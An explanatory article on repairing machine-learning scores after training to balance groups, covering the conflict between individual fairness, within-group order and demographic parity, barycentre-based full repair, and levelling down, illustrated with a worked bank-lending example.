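# Individual and Group Fairness in Score Repair After Training

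## Scores, groups and three demands on a repaired score

Score repair is a way of reducing differences between groups of people in the output of a machine-learning model without changing the model. Each score the model has produced is replaced with a new one, usually by a separate rule for each group. Computer scientists call this post-processing, and they have studied it mostly for decisions about loans, jobs, university places and criminal justice. The problem is that if the scores of two groups follow different distributions, a repair that evens out the groups will give different new scores to people who started with the same one.

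### Scores, cutoffs and protected groups

A score is a number that a model assigns to a person as a prediction. The best-known kind is the credit score, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *What is a credit score?* defines as a prediction of credit behaviour, such as how likely someone is to repay a loan on time. Most credit scores lie between 300 and 850, and a higher score usually makes a loan cheaper and easier to get.

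A cutoff can turn a score into a decision, as when the lender accepts everyone above a certain number and rejects the rest, but not every use works this way. In *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) distinguish "hard" yes-or-no decisions from "soft" scores. They expect soft scores to matter most when the stakes are high, because a person then often reads the score and makes the final decision. A repair that evens out one yes-or-no decision may leave the underlying scores as uneven as before.

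A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. For US lending, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. The same rule ended the older reading of the act, under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects alone. Combining three yes-or-no characteristics gives eight possible groups, some of which may contain very few people.

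### Repair before, during or after training

A developer can try to narrow the differences between groups at three points. She can change the data before training, for instance by relabelling or reweighting records. She can change the training itself, typically by adding a penalty for those differences. Or she can leave the trained model alone and change its outputs, which is score repair. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 publications, of which 123 describe methods applied before training, 212 during it and 56 after it, with some counted more than once.

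So repair after training had drawn the least research, yet for many users it is the only kind available. Banks are the standard example. The CFPB (2011) reported that lenders use many scoring models, most widely the FICO scores sold by the Fair Isaac Corporation. Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann (2017) point out in *Matching Code and Law* that a bank that buys its scores has access to neither the training data nor the model. It therefore cannot reweight the training records or add a penalty during training, but it has the scores and can adjust them.

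Colleges that buy software to flag students at risk of dropping out are in much the same position. According to *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), vendor contracts generally bar the buyer from the model's training procedure, parameters and architecture. The college can still alter the data it feeds in, but it cannot predict the effect without inspecting the model, so it is left with adjusting the outputs. McConvey and colleagues tried six after-the-fact methods on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, under simulated contract limits. The methods moved errors from group to group without consistently reducing the disparities. Two of them favoured groups that were already better off, because the implementations used a group's size to judge whether it was disadvantaged.

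*Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) tested 11,000 models and found that adjusting only the outputs of the most accurate one matched or beat every fairness method evaluated, although many researchers had assumed that working only on outputs reduces accuracy. Fairness methods start from different underlying models, so a method may look good merely because its underlying model is better. To compare the underlying scores, Cruz and Hardt took every trained model, with or without a fairness constraint, and chose for each group the cutoff that gave the best accuracy with fairness ignored. They then took the single most accurate model and set group-specific cutoffs on it for each tolerated level of disparity. The tests measured fairness as equal error rates across groups, which differs from the equal score distributions defined below, and used tables of census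 and medical survey records, so the result may not carry over to images or text.

Later results are more mixed. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one off-the-shelf cutoff repair to eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending. When the groups' selection rates started more than 20 percentage points apart, the repair reduced the disparity in 9 of 14 cases. When they started less than 5 points apart, it made things worse in 3 of only 4 cases. All five failures among the large gaps reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or fitted the cutoffs on held-out data, which suggests that small samples and overfitting caused much of the harm.

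Repair after training requires knowing each person's group when scoring them, because the rule differs by group. Defrance and colleagues note that this raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible in practice.

### Ranks within a group

Comparing groups whose scores cover different ranges requires a common measure, usually each person's position in their own group. The *cumulative distribution function*, F, gives the share of a group that scores at or below a given score. In a group of five applicants with scores of 31, 38, 44, 52 and 57, three score 44 or less, so F(44) = 0.6. The applicant who scored 44 therefore has a *within-group rank* of 0.6.

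The *quantile function*, Q, maps a rank back to a score. Q(u) is the lowest score at which F reaches at least u. Q(0.6) and Q(0.5) are both 44, because only 40% of the group scores 38 or lower and the next score, 44, takes the share past one half. With thousands of applicants, these jumps are too small to matter.

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) use salaries to explain ranks in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*. Suppose a model predicts a market salary for a job candidate, and 70% of her group would earn that much or less. Her counterpart in the other group is the person at the same 70% rank there, even if their predicted salaries differ.

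Now take a bank with two groups of applicants, A and B, equal in size. A's scores spread evenly from 20 to 60, so each ten-point band holds a quarter of the group. B's spread evenly from 30 to 90, with a sixth of the group in each band. The functions are then straight lines:

F_A(s) = (s − 20) / 40 and Q_A(u) = 20 + 40u

F_B(s) = (s − 30) / 60 and Q_B(u) = 30 + 60u

| Within-group rank | Score in A | Score in B |
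|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 75 |
| 1 | 60 | 90 |

An applicant in group B always has one and a half times the score of the applicant in group A with the same rank. Applicants with the same score therefore rank differently in the two groups. For example, a score of 50 has rank 0.75 in A but only 1/3 in B.

The bank can lend to a quarter of all applicants and picks those with the highest scores. The two groups are the same size, and half of B but nobody in A scores above 60, so the cutoff is 60. The selection-rate ratio, which is the lower of the two groups' selection rates divided by the higher, is 0. Under a US rule of thumb, it should be at least 0.8.

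### The three demands

The repair map for group A, T_A, turns a raw score x into a repaired score T_A(x), and T_B is the repair map for group B.

**Individual fairness** is the demand that similar people receive similar scores or decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues defined it mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their definition uses a distance d(x, y) between any two people, which is close to 0 when they are alike in what matters for the task. The decision rule may involve chance, so each person has some probability of getting a loan, and the difference between two people's probabilities may not exceed the distance between them. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. A sharp cutoff at 60 breaks this rule for similar applicants who score 59 and 61, because one has no chance of a loan and the other is certain to get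 one.

Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz condition: a bound on how fast an output can change as the input changes. For a repair map, with the raw score as the measure of who is similar, it reads

|T_g(x) − T_h(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

for any person in group g with raw score x and any person in group h with raw score y. The constant L caps the stretching. With L = 1 a gap of five raw points can never become more than five repaired points, and with L = 2 it can grow to ten. If x and y are equal, the right-hand side is 0 whatever L is, so two people with the same raw score must get the same repaired score even when one is in A and the other in B. Zehlike and colleagues ask for less and apply the condition only inside each group. They also warn against pushing L down as far as it will go, because at L = 0 everyone gets the same score. In their view a good repair keeps the gaps between members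 of a group as close as possible to what they were.

Measuring similarity by the raw score falls short of what Dwork and colleagues wanted, which was a public distance, open to revision, that captures the truth about people or at least society's best approximation of it. They conceded that justifying access to such a distance was among the hardest parts of their proposal. Zehlike and colleagues reply that little is lost by using the raw score, for two reasons. First, one of the examples Dwork and colleagues give is similarity in creditworthiness, and a credit score is the practical measure of that. Second, anyone who had an objective distance could select people with it directly and would not need scores. The second argument is weak, because a distance gives how far apart two applicants are but not which of them is the better risk. The first is stronger, but relying on raw scores means that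 any bias in them carries over into the measure of similarity. If some bias has pushed every score in A down to two thirds of its proper value, then an A applicant at 40 and a B applicant at 60 are in truth alike, but a condition that uses raw scores will treat them as 20 points apart. Zehlike and colleagues accept this as long as the scores stay somewhat close to the truth, and would discard a model whose scores did not.

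**Within-group monotonicity** is the demand that a repair never reverses the order of two members of the same group:

T_g(x) ≤ T_g(y) whenever x ≤ y, for each group g.

This demand allows ties but not reversals. Without it, a bank could even out its selection rates while picking people carelessly, say by lending to a quarter of A drawn by lot, or even to the quarter with the lowest scores. Dwork and colleagues include a similar case in their list of evils, in which a firm deals with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to prove a point.

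The same name has a second meaning. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses it to describe scores for which, within each group, people with higher scores are at least as likely to be qualified as people with lower scores. A clearer name for this is *outcome monotonicity within groups*. A repair can satisfy the first property while the repaired scores lack the second. This happens if the repair keeps everyone in A in the old order but that order was wrong, for example because applicants at 50 repaid less often than applicants at 40.

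**Demographic parity** is the demand that scores have the same distribution in every group. Write F*_A and F*_B for the cumulative distribution functions of the repaired scores. Then

F*_A(t) = F*_B(t) for every score t.

Chzhen and colleagues express this condition as a requirement that the largest gap between the two functions be zero. For the bank's raw scores, the largest gap is 0.5. It occurs at the bank's cutoff of 60, since all of A but only half of B scores 60 or lower.

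Many papers use a weaker version of parity based only on decisions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines parity as equal shares of positive decisions. The bank could meet this definition without changing any scores by using cutoffs of 50 for A and 75 for B, which select a quarter of each group. But if it later has more money to lend and lowers both cutoffs by ten points, it accepts half of A and about 42% of B, and parity is lost. To avoid relying on cutoffs, *findr* (2026), a method for credit-risk models, adds a training penalty on the distance between the groups' whole score distributions. If those distributions match, the groups have equal acceptance rates at every common cutoff.

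The decision maker has an interest too, which is that the scores should change as little as possible, since the bank paid for the information in them. Zehlike and colleagues measure the loss by squared change. Leaving aside a constant factor, it is

w_A · (average of (T_A(x) − x)² in A) + w_B · (average of (T_B(x) − x)² in B)

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of the population, here one half each. They choose squares because they expect a score to lose its use ever faster as it drifts from the best estimate. Squares also favour sharing the movement between the groups. The average score is 40 in A and 60 in B. Raising everyone in A by 20 points closes that gap at a cost of ½ · 400 = 200. Raising A by 10 and lowering B by 10 closes it too, for 100. (Neither shift brings parity, because B's scores are also more spread out.) For a bank with one fixed cutoff, squared change is a crude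 stand-in for money: moving an applicant from 25 to 35 alters no decision and moving one from 55 to 65 does, yet both count the same.

The bank's unrepaired scores satisfy individual fairness with L = 1 and keep applicants in order, but they fail parity. A repair can achieve parity while fully meeting the other two demands only if it gives every applicant the same score.

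## Why the three demands conflict

### One map for everyone

If similarity is measured by raw score, individual fairness requires the bank to give an A applicant and a B applicant with equal raw scores the same repaired score. A's raw scores run from 20 to 60 and B's from 30 to 90, so T_A and T_B must agree between 30 and 60, and together they form a single repair map T on scores from 20 to 90. Within-group monotonicity means T never decreases within either group's range. Because the two ranges overlap, T never decreases anywhere from 20 to 90.

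Suppose T changes value at some raw score c, so that everyone up to c gets a repaired score of at most t and everyone above c gets more than t. Then a share F_A(c) of A and a share F_B(c) of B have repaired scores of at most t. Parity requires these shares to be equal, so T can change value only at scores where F_A(c) = F_B(c).

For the bank, the difference F_A(s) − F_B(s) is

(s − 20) / 40 for s from 20 to 30,

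s / 120 for s from 30 to 60,

(90 − s) / 60 for s from 60 to 90.

This is positive everywhere between 20 and 90, so T cannot change value anywhere in that range and every applicant gets the same score. A jump at 50, for example, would leave three quarters of A but only one third of B below 50.

A constant score does meet all three demands, but nobody would want it. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) repeat the philosopher Fleisher's point that a model that gives everyone the same outcome satisfies individual fairness but is clearly unfair. With a constant score, the bank would also have to hand out its loans by lottery.

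Zehlike and colleagues state the result for any groups with different raw distributions, which is slightly too strong. If the distributions of A and B differed only above a score of 40, the bank could leave scores up to 40 alone and cut every higher score to 40. This repair meets all three demands with L = 1, although it erases the differences among applicants who scored above 40. It is not enough for the two functions to cross at a single score, because T would have to jump there, which the Lipschitz condition forbids. The argument also holds only if T keeps people in order, since a single map that may reorder them can reach parity.

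To reach parity, keep the order within each group and still tell applicants apart, the bank therefore needs a different map for each group, so applicants from different groups with equal scores get different repaired scores. The gap between them, measured in rank, is the same whichever common distribution the bank picks, because applicants with the same within-group rank get the same repaired score. An A applicant who scored 50 ends up three quarters of the way up the common distribution, and a B applicant who scored 50 ends up a third of the way up. The gap is the s / 120 from above, which is 25 percentage points for two applicants at 30 and 50 points for two at 60. Some applicants also overtake people who scored higher. An A applicant at 45 has rank 0.625 and passes a B applicant at 60, whose rank is 0.5.

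### How large a gap individual fairness allows

Dwork and colleagues also worked out how far from parity two groups can be when individual fairness holds. The limit is the *earthmover distance* between the groups, the simplest version of the Wasserstein distance. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains it as the smallest total distance that units of sand must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For single-number scores, this total is smallest when each person moves to the score at the same rank in the other group. In the bank's case, people move 10 points at the bottom and 30 at the top, or 20 on average.

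Suppose the bank decides by lottery and counts 100 points as a distance of 1, so that each point of difference in score allows one percentage point of difference in the chance of a loan. If we pair each A applicant with the B applicant of the same rank, the chances within a pair can differ by at most the distance between the two applicants, which averages 0.2 across pairs. The average chances of the two groups can therefore differ by at most 20 percentage points. A lottery in which each applicant's chance in percent equals her score reaches this limit, with an average chance of 40% for A and 60% for B. Dwork and colleagues prove in general that no Lipschitz rule can exceed the limit, and that some rule reaches it if no two people are more than 1 apart.

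So individual fairness brings approximate parity when the groups are already alike, and otherwise permits a gap as large as the difference between them. The lottery above has a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, below 0.8. The bank could shrink the gap by counting 200 points as a distance of 1, which lowers the cap on the gap to 10 percentage points. But then its best and worst applicants, 70 points apart, could differ by only 35 percentage points in their chance of a loan. According to *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (2021), individual fairness also pushes a model towards equal accuracy across groups when the Wasserstein distance between them is small.

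### Keeping the condition inside each group

If the groups are far apart and a lender requires parity, the Lipschitz condition can force the lender to treat everyone almost the same. Dwork and colleagues show this with an example whose proportions fit a population of 1,000, of whom 100 belong to a protected group S. The metric roughly follows credit scores and splits people into a low cluster and a high cluster, with small distances within each cluster and large distances between them. The low cluster holds 90 members of S and 90 of the 900 others. A lender has two loan advertisements, one with better terms.

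Suppose, for simplicity, that all of S is in the low cluster. Parity requires S to see the better advertisement as often as people outside S do. The others in the low cluster resemble S, so they must see it at S's rate. People in the high cluster must then see it at that rate too, or the average for people outside S would differ from the average for S. Everyone therefore has the same chance of seeing the better advertisement, regardless of credit. Giving up parity is also risky. A lender hostile to S could replace the low cluster's advertisement with an insulting one, which would drive away 90% of S and only 10% of everyone else.

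"Fairness Through Awareness" resolves the conflict by dropping the Lipschitz condition between groups and keeping it within each group. First, the lender gives each member of S a lottery over the people outside S. The lotteries together must cover those people evenly, similar members of S must get similar lotteries, and the average distance between a person and her possible counterparts must be as small as these rules allow. Next, the lender finds the best Lipschitz rule for the people outside S, including the loss from applying each decision to the matched members of S. Each member of S then gets the treatment of a counterpart drawn from her lottery.

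This produces parity up to a chosen tolerance and satisfies the Lipschitz condition within each group. The condition fails across groups, but on average the excess is no larger than the distance between people and their counterparts. Dwork and colleagues chose to give up this part of the condition because preferential treatment means treating members of different groups differently, and because a metric may be less reliable when it compares people across groups. The narrower condition of Zehlike and colleagues also drops the requirement across groups. None of this answers the complaint of a B applicant who scores 50 and sees an A applicant with the same score do better.

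### Later theorems and their assumptions

Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, prove that the conflict arises for repairs that a decision maker might actually use. They exclude the constant score by considering only the repair that reaches parity with the smallest squared change. They assume that the raw scores lack parity and that each group's map gives a repaired score for every possible raw score, including scores that nobody in the group has had so far. The repair then violates the Lipschitz condition for every constant L.

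The groups' raw scores have different distributions and their repaired scores have the same one, so the two groups' repair maps must differ at some raw score y. Two people with that score, one from each group, then get different repaired scores, although individual fairness allows them a difference of at most L · |y − y| = 0. The same holds for every partial repair that makes the best tradeoff between score change and remaining disparity, because the difference between the two people's scores is smaller than under full repair but not zero.

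The assumption about every possible score matters when the groups' scores don't overlap. If A's scores ran from 20 to 30 and B's from 60 to 90, the bank could stretch A's scores and squeeze B's so that both groups spread evenly from 40 to 60. That repair would achieve parity and satisfy the Lipschitz condition with L = 2 for every applicant the bank has. Xu and Strohmer reply that a well-designed repair should be able to handle any applicant, which seems right, because the next A applicant might score 65. In their February 2026 review, Benítez-Peña and colleagues give a shorter, informal version of the argument without this assumption and conclude that parity breaks individual fairness whenever the groups' scores differ. Omitting the assumption makes no difference for groups with overlapping scores, such as the bank's.

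Adding random noise does not remove the problem. If the noise averages to zero, two people with the same raw score still have different expected scores after the repair. If the noise has the same distribution for both, the distributions of their final scores still differ. Xu and Strohmer concede that enough noise would make the two kinds of fairness compatible, but only by making the decision a lottery in which qualifications no longer count.

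A looser definition helps. Under *(ε, δ) individual fairness*, any two people whose raw scores are less than ε apart must get repaired scores less than δ apart. Two people with equal raw scores can then get different repaired scores, as long as the gap stays below δ. A full repair meets this definition if it changes nobody's score by more than (δ − ε) / 2, because two scores that start less than ε apart will then end less than δ apart. For example, if the bank's repair changed nobody's score by more than 15 points, applicants within 5 points of each other would end up within 35.

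The required gap between δ and ε can be large. For a linear model that predicted the grades of 20,454 law students, Xu and Strohmer calculated that the repair would change any student's predicted grade by at most 0.959. Their guarantee therefore covers the full repair only if δ exceeds ε by about 1.9. If δ exceeds ε by 30% of that amount, the guarantee covers repairs that go up to 30% of the way to parity. These are worst-case bounds, so most similar students would end up closer together than the bounds allow.

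These results concern the conflict between individual fairness and parity. Chouldechova's better-known 2017 theorem, which Narla recounts, is about a different conflict, among several group measures when the groups' base rates differ.

### Do raw scores show who is similar?

In every argument so far, the raw score determines who counts as similar. Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict comes from this choice and that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. Treating like cases alike requires first deciding which features make two cases alike. Two people with the same exam mark may not be equally able if one of them sat the exam in her second language.

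His main example is college admission. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that adversity costs applicants from group A an average of 100 points on the SAT, a US admissions test. It can build this into the distance between people, so that an A applicant with 1500 counts as similar to a B applicant with 1600. A B applicant may then lose a place to an A applicant with a lower mark without any breach of individual fairness. If the panel concludes instead that the gap reflects personal choices, it can compare raw marks, and it can pick a group measure that leaves the gap alone. One such measure is equal calibration, under which a given score means the same chance of success in both groups. Binns pairs the measures like this:

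| Assumed cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance between raw scores | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted by group | Demographic parity |

The measures within each row are compatible, but combining one from each row creates a conflict. The theorems above combine raw distance with parity. Combining adjusted distance with equal calibration also creates a conflict, but in this case individual fairness favors the disadvantaged group.

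Binns also addresses the feeling that group measures fail to treat people as individuals. He argues that individual fairness fails in the same way, because it generalises over smaller groups, giving everyone with the same features the same outcome without anyone examining the particular case.

The two rows correspond to two worldviews that Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) had already described in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities a decision maker cares about, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the measurements she has, such as a survey score for perseverance. The qualities form the *construct space* and the measurements the *observed space*. In the worldview "what you see is what you get", distances between people are almost the same in both spaces. In the worldview "we're all equal", the groups have almost the same distribution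 in the construct space, so any large difference between their measurements comes from the measurement process. In a second reading of "we're all equal", the groups do differ, but for reasons outside people's control that the decision should ignore.

Each worldview supports one kind of fairness. Under "what you see is what you get", a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly also treats truly similar people similarly. Yes-or-no decisions are an exception, because any cutoff breaks individual fairness. Under "we're all equal", a rule that gives the groups the same distribution of decisions does not discriminate between them. These guarantees fail under the wrong worldview. If the groups truly differ and biased measurement only exaggerates the difference, giving them the same distribution of decisions discriminates against the group that does better, because its members get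 worse decisions than less able members of the other group.

The objection removes the conflict in the bank's earlier case, in which bias has pushed every A score down to two thirds of its proper value. A's proper scores are then 1.5 times the recorded ones and spread evenly from 30 to 90, exactly like B's. The bank can multiply A's scores by 1.5 and leave B's alone. This gives parity, keeps everyone in order, and satisfies individual fairness with L = 1 if similarity is measured by proper scores.

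Now suppose that bias explains only part of the score gap and has pushed A's scores down to four fifths of their proper value. A's proper scores range from 25 to 75, and the cumulative distribution functions still never meet between 25 and 90, so the impossibility argument applies to the proper scores as it did to the raw ones. Of two applicants whose proper score is 50, parity puts the one from A halfway up the common distribution and the one from B a third of the way up. Their ranks differ by 17 percentage points, compared with 42 under the raw scores. Binns considers only the extremes, where the score gap is due entirely to injustice or entirely to choice, and those are the cases in which his objection succeeds completely.

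He could answer that a bank with this intermediate belief has no reason to demand full parity, and should multiply A's scores by 1.25 and accept the difference that remains. Zehlike and colleagues allow for something similar in their repair, whose strength θ lets a decision maker choose a position between the two worldviews. But beliefs about bias are not the only reason to want parity. Wu and colleagues mention goals such as diversity and balanced access to education and jobs, and the second reading of "we're all equal" asks for parity even where the scores are right. A bank that considers two applicants equally likely to repay, and still treats them differently for one of these reasons, faces a real conflict between parity and individual fairness. It could redefine "similar" until the difference disappears, and Dwork and colleagues suggest a similar approach, searching for the metric closest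 to the original one under which the groups are near each other. But then parity and individual fairness agree because the bank chose a metric that makes them agree.

"We're all equal" also concerns whole groups and does not determine which member of A corresponds to which member of B. Multiplying by 1.5 is right only if bias lowered everyone's score in A by the same proportion. Suppose two applicants in A both have a proper score of 60, but their recorded scores are 30 and 50. The repair gives them 45 and 75. The groups now match, but two equally good applicants are 30 points apart. To remove the conflict for individuals, the bank must assume both that A and B are equal and that bias left the order within A intact.

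Evidence can support or weaken these assumptions but seldom settles which is right, because nobody observes the construct space. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which SAT verbal questions functioned differently for African-American test takers, which is a reason not to take those scores at face value. A bank could check whether A applicants who scored 40 repay as often as B applicants who scored 60, but repayment records can also be biased. Binns gives a lending example in which clerks are more lenient with men over repayment deadlines, so the men's records look better than their behaviour. If the bank's clerks had favoured B in this way, the check would overstate how well B's applicants repay and so understate how far bias had lowered A's scores.

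## Full repair: giving every group the same score distribution

Suppose the bank wants full parity, either because it distrusts A's scores or because it wants both groups to borrow equally often. *Full repair* gets there in two steps. The bank finds the applicant's within-group rank, then gives her the score at that rank in one common distribution. If Q* is the quantile function of the common distribution, the repair map for group g is

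T_g(x) = Q*(F_g(x))

In a large group without ties, ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so every group's repaired scores follow the common distribution, which gives parity. Nobody overtakes a member of her own group, because F_g and Q* never decrease. Both properties hold for any common distribution, so the bank still has to choose one.

### The least costly common distribution

Start with a fixed target. Many maps would give A's scores a particular distribution, including maps that shuffle people, but the one with the smallest squared change never reverses anybody. To see why, take two members of A with raw scores x < y, and suppose a map gives the lower scorer p and the higher scorer q, with p > q. If the two exchange repaired scores, the distribution stays the same and the total squared change falls by

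(p − x)² + (q − y)² − (q − x)² − (p − y)² = 2(p − q)(y − x)

which is always positive. If applicants at 30 and 50 got 60 and 40, for example, the squared change would be 900 + 100 = 1,000, and after the exchange it would be only 200. The best map is therefore increasing, which means that it matches ranks. A bank that asks only for parity and the least squared change gets within-group monotonicity as well.

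Now for the target itself. Under rank matching, a person at rank u in group g moves from Q_g(u) to Q*(u), so the total squared change is

w_A · (average over u of (Q*(u) − Q_A(u))²) + w_B · (average over u of (Q*(u) − Q_B(u))²)

Each average is the squared Wasserstein distance between a group's raw distribution and the common one, in the rank-by-rank form that *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2025) gives. The distribution that minimises the weighted sum is the *barycentre*.

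Each rank can be solved separately. At rank 0.5 the bank's groups have scores of 40 and 60, so the bank needs the number q that minimises ½(q − 40)² + ½(q − 60)². The slope of this expression is (q − 40) + (q − 60), which is zero at q = 50. At any rank the answer is the weighted average of the groups' scores:

Q*(u) = w_A · Q_A(u) + w_B · Q_B(u)

Q_A and Q_B are both nondecreasing, so their average is too, and the separate answers together form a valid quantile function. With more groups, the sum has more terms.

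Chzhen and colleagues prove this result for regression. In their salary example, a candidate's repaired salary is a weighted average of her own predicted salary and that of the person at the same rank in the other group, so both get the same repaired salary.

They also show that the repair is optimal in a stronger sense. If the raw score is the best possible prediction of the outcome, the squared error of any other score equals the unavoidable error plus that score's squared distance from the raw score. The parity score closest to the raw score is therefore the most accurate one. Real scores are never the best possible predictions, but *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) shows that repairing the output of an optimal ordinary regression method can give the best worst-case accuracy that parity allows. Researchers can thus work on better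 ordinary predictions and leave parity to the repair.

### The bank's scores after full repair

The bank's groups are equal in size, so the common quantile function is

Q*(u) = ½(20 + 40u) + ½(30 + 60u) = 25 + 50u

and the common distribution runs evenly from 25 to 75. Putting each group's ranks into this function gives

T_A(x) = 25 + 50 · (x − 20) / 40 = 1.25x

T_B(x) = 25 + 50 · (x − 30) / 60 = (5/6)x

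| Within-group rank | Raw score in A | Raw score in B | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 75 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 75 |

An applicant from A with a raw score of 60 has the highest score in her group and gets a repaired score of 75. An applicant from B with the same raw score is in the middle of her group and gets 50.

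Many people also change places. Pick one applicant from each group at random, with rank u in A and rank v in B. The A applicant has the lower raw score but the higher repaired score when

v < u < 0.25 + 1.5v

and this is true of 31.25% of all such pairs. No pair swaps the other way, because an A applicant with a higher raw score than a B applicant always has a higher rank too. Before the repair the A applicant was ahead in 18.75% of pairs, and afterwards she is ahead in 50%.

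The share of cross-group pairs that swap order grows as the groups' score distributions move apart. Zehlike and colleagues describe a college where group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and group B's, with the same shape, run from 0.5 to 1. Full repair moves both groups to the barycentre, which runs from 0.25 to 0.75. Everyone in B started ahead of everyone in A, but after repair half of all cross-group pairs have swapped order. The best applicant in A and the worst in B, who had almost the same raw score, end up at opposite ends of the repaired scale.

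The repair leaves the average score of all applicants at 50. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023) point out in *Parametric Fairness with Statistical Guarantees* that an employer who repairs salaries this way keeps the same total wage bill. The total for a single pair can still change. If A makes up 10% of staff, and a person in A earns 40 while their counterpart in B earns 60, both get 58 after the repair, so the pair costs 116 instead of 100. But B has nine people for every one in A, and their losses of 2 each offset the gain of 18.

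### What the optimality theorem covers

Full repair is the method of Zehlike and colleagues at θ = 1. They prove that, among all common distributions and all maps onto them, the barycentre with rank matching gives the smallest squared change in scores. It also distorts the gaps between members of the same group the least, and it keeps those members in order if the score is a single number.

They measure the damage by squaring the change in each pair's gap, averaging over pairs and halving the result. For example, two A applicants at 30 and 50 end up 25 points apart instead of 20. For the bank, this measure is about 8.3 and the total squared change is about 108.3. The other 100 comes from closing the difference between the group averages, which moves everyone in a group by the same amount and so leaves the gaps within the group unchanged. Shifting the whole common distribution up or down would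 also leave these gaps unchanged, so the gap measure doesn't determine the target, but the total squared change does.

The theorem assumes that each group's scores follow a continuous distribution with finite variance. In practice this means large groups in which few people have exactly the same score.

Even the smallest possible damage may be large for some people. If nobody in B scored between 50 and 70, Q_B would jump by 20 points at some rank, and the common quantile function would jump by 10. Two A applicants with almost the same raw score, one just below that rank and one just above, would end up 10 points apart. No constant L could then satisfy the Lipschitz condition, even within A. Zehlike and colleagues identify such gaps in the target distribution as the main obstacle to a Lipschitz guarantee, so they use an average over pairs.

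### Other targets

If the bank chooses a common distribution other than the barycentre, the squared change increases by exactly the squared Wasserstein distance between the two. This follows from the same calculation at each rank.

An alternative target is the advantaged group's distribution. Dwork and colleagues use it in their method, which gives members of the protected group the treatment that counterparts outside the group receive. In the bank's case, A's scores would rise by half and B's would not change.

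| Common distribution | Range | A applicant at 60 gets | B applicant at 60 gets | Squared change | Share of each group above 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barycentre | 25 to 75 | 75 | 50 | 108 | 30% |
| B's own | 30 to 90 | 90 | 60 | 217 | 50% |
| A's own | 20 to 60 | 60 | 40 | 217 | 0% |

If the bank lends to the top quarter of applicants, the choice of target makes no difference, because all three targets put the same people in the top quarter. It matters if the bank keeps a fixed cutoff, or if the score also sets the interest rate.

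Zehlike and colleagues prefer the barycentre because it changes scores least and because it doesn't impose the distribution of a privileged or majority group on everyone else. The second reason is weak when the groups differ in size, because the barycentre weights each group by its share of the population. If A made up 10% of applicants, the common distribution would run from 29 to 87, almost the same as B's.

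Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, use the same rank matching but repair the columns of a dataset before training instead of a model's scores. At each rank they take the median of the groups' values, which minimises the sum of the ordinary Wasserstein distances, without squares or weights for group size. With two groups, any value between the two is a median, and their example uses the midpoint. In their invented SAT data, a man with 500 and a woman with 750 hold the same rank in their groups, so both get 625. If the two groups are the same size, the midpoint is also the barycentre.

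With three groups, the median and average methods can give different results. Suppose three equally large groups have scores of 40, 60 and 95 at some rank. The median is 60 and the average is 65. If the third group's score were 120, the median would still be 60 but the average would rise to about 73. So using the median prevents one unusual group from pulling the other groups' scores toward its own, but it moves the unusual group's scores much further.

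A decision maker may also expect the scores to have a particular shape. Hu and colleagues mention a university that expects grades to follow a bell curve. They restrict the target to distributions of the expected shape and look for the one closest to the barycentre.

All these formulas treat every group the same way, whether or not it has suffered discrimination. If a usually disadvantaged group does unusually well one year, repairing to the barycentre lowers its scores. Zehlike and colleagues therefore advise looking at how each group performed before repairing the scores.

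### Levelling down

The barycentre lowers every score in B by a sixth, which may not be acceptable. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to *levelling down*, their term for closing a gap partly by making the better-off group worse off when this does nothing for the other group.

Their main example is cancer screening. A system misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can flag more Black patients for follow-up, which will catch more cancers but also cause some false alarms. Suppose a gap remains when further false alarms become unacceptable. The developer could still close it by flagging fewer white patients, but then more white patients would have undiagnosed cancer and no Black patient would be better off.

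Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to the definition of parity, which requires equal rates but does not set their level, so accepting everyone or no one satisfies it. Developers then choose the most accurate model that satisfies parity. Changing the least certain decisions in both groups reduces accuracy the least, so the advantaged group loses some of its positive decisions. The researchers ran the introductory example of Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, on US income data with three fairness measures, and each time the advantaged group's rate fell as the other group's rose. They add that fairness reports usually give only the difference between groups, which hides the fall.

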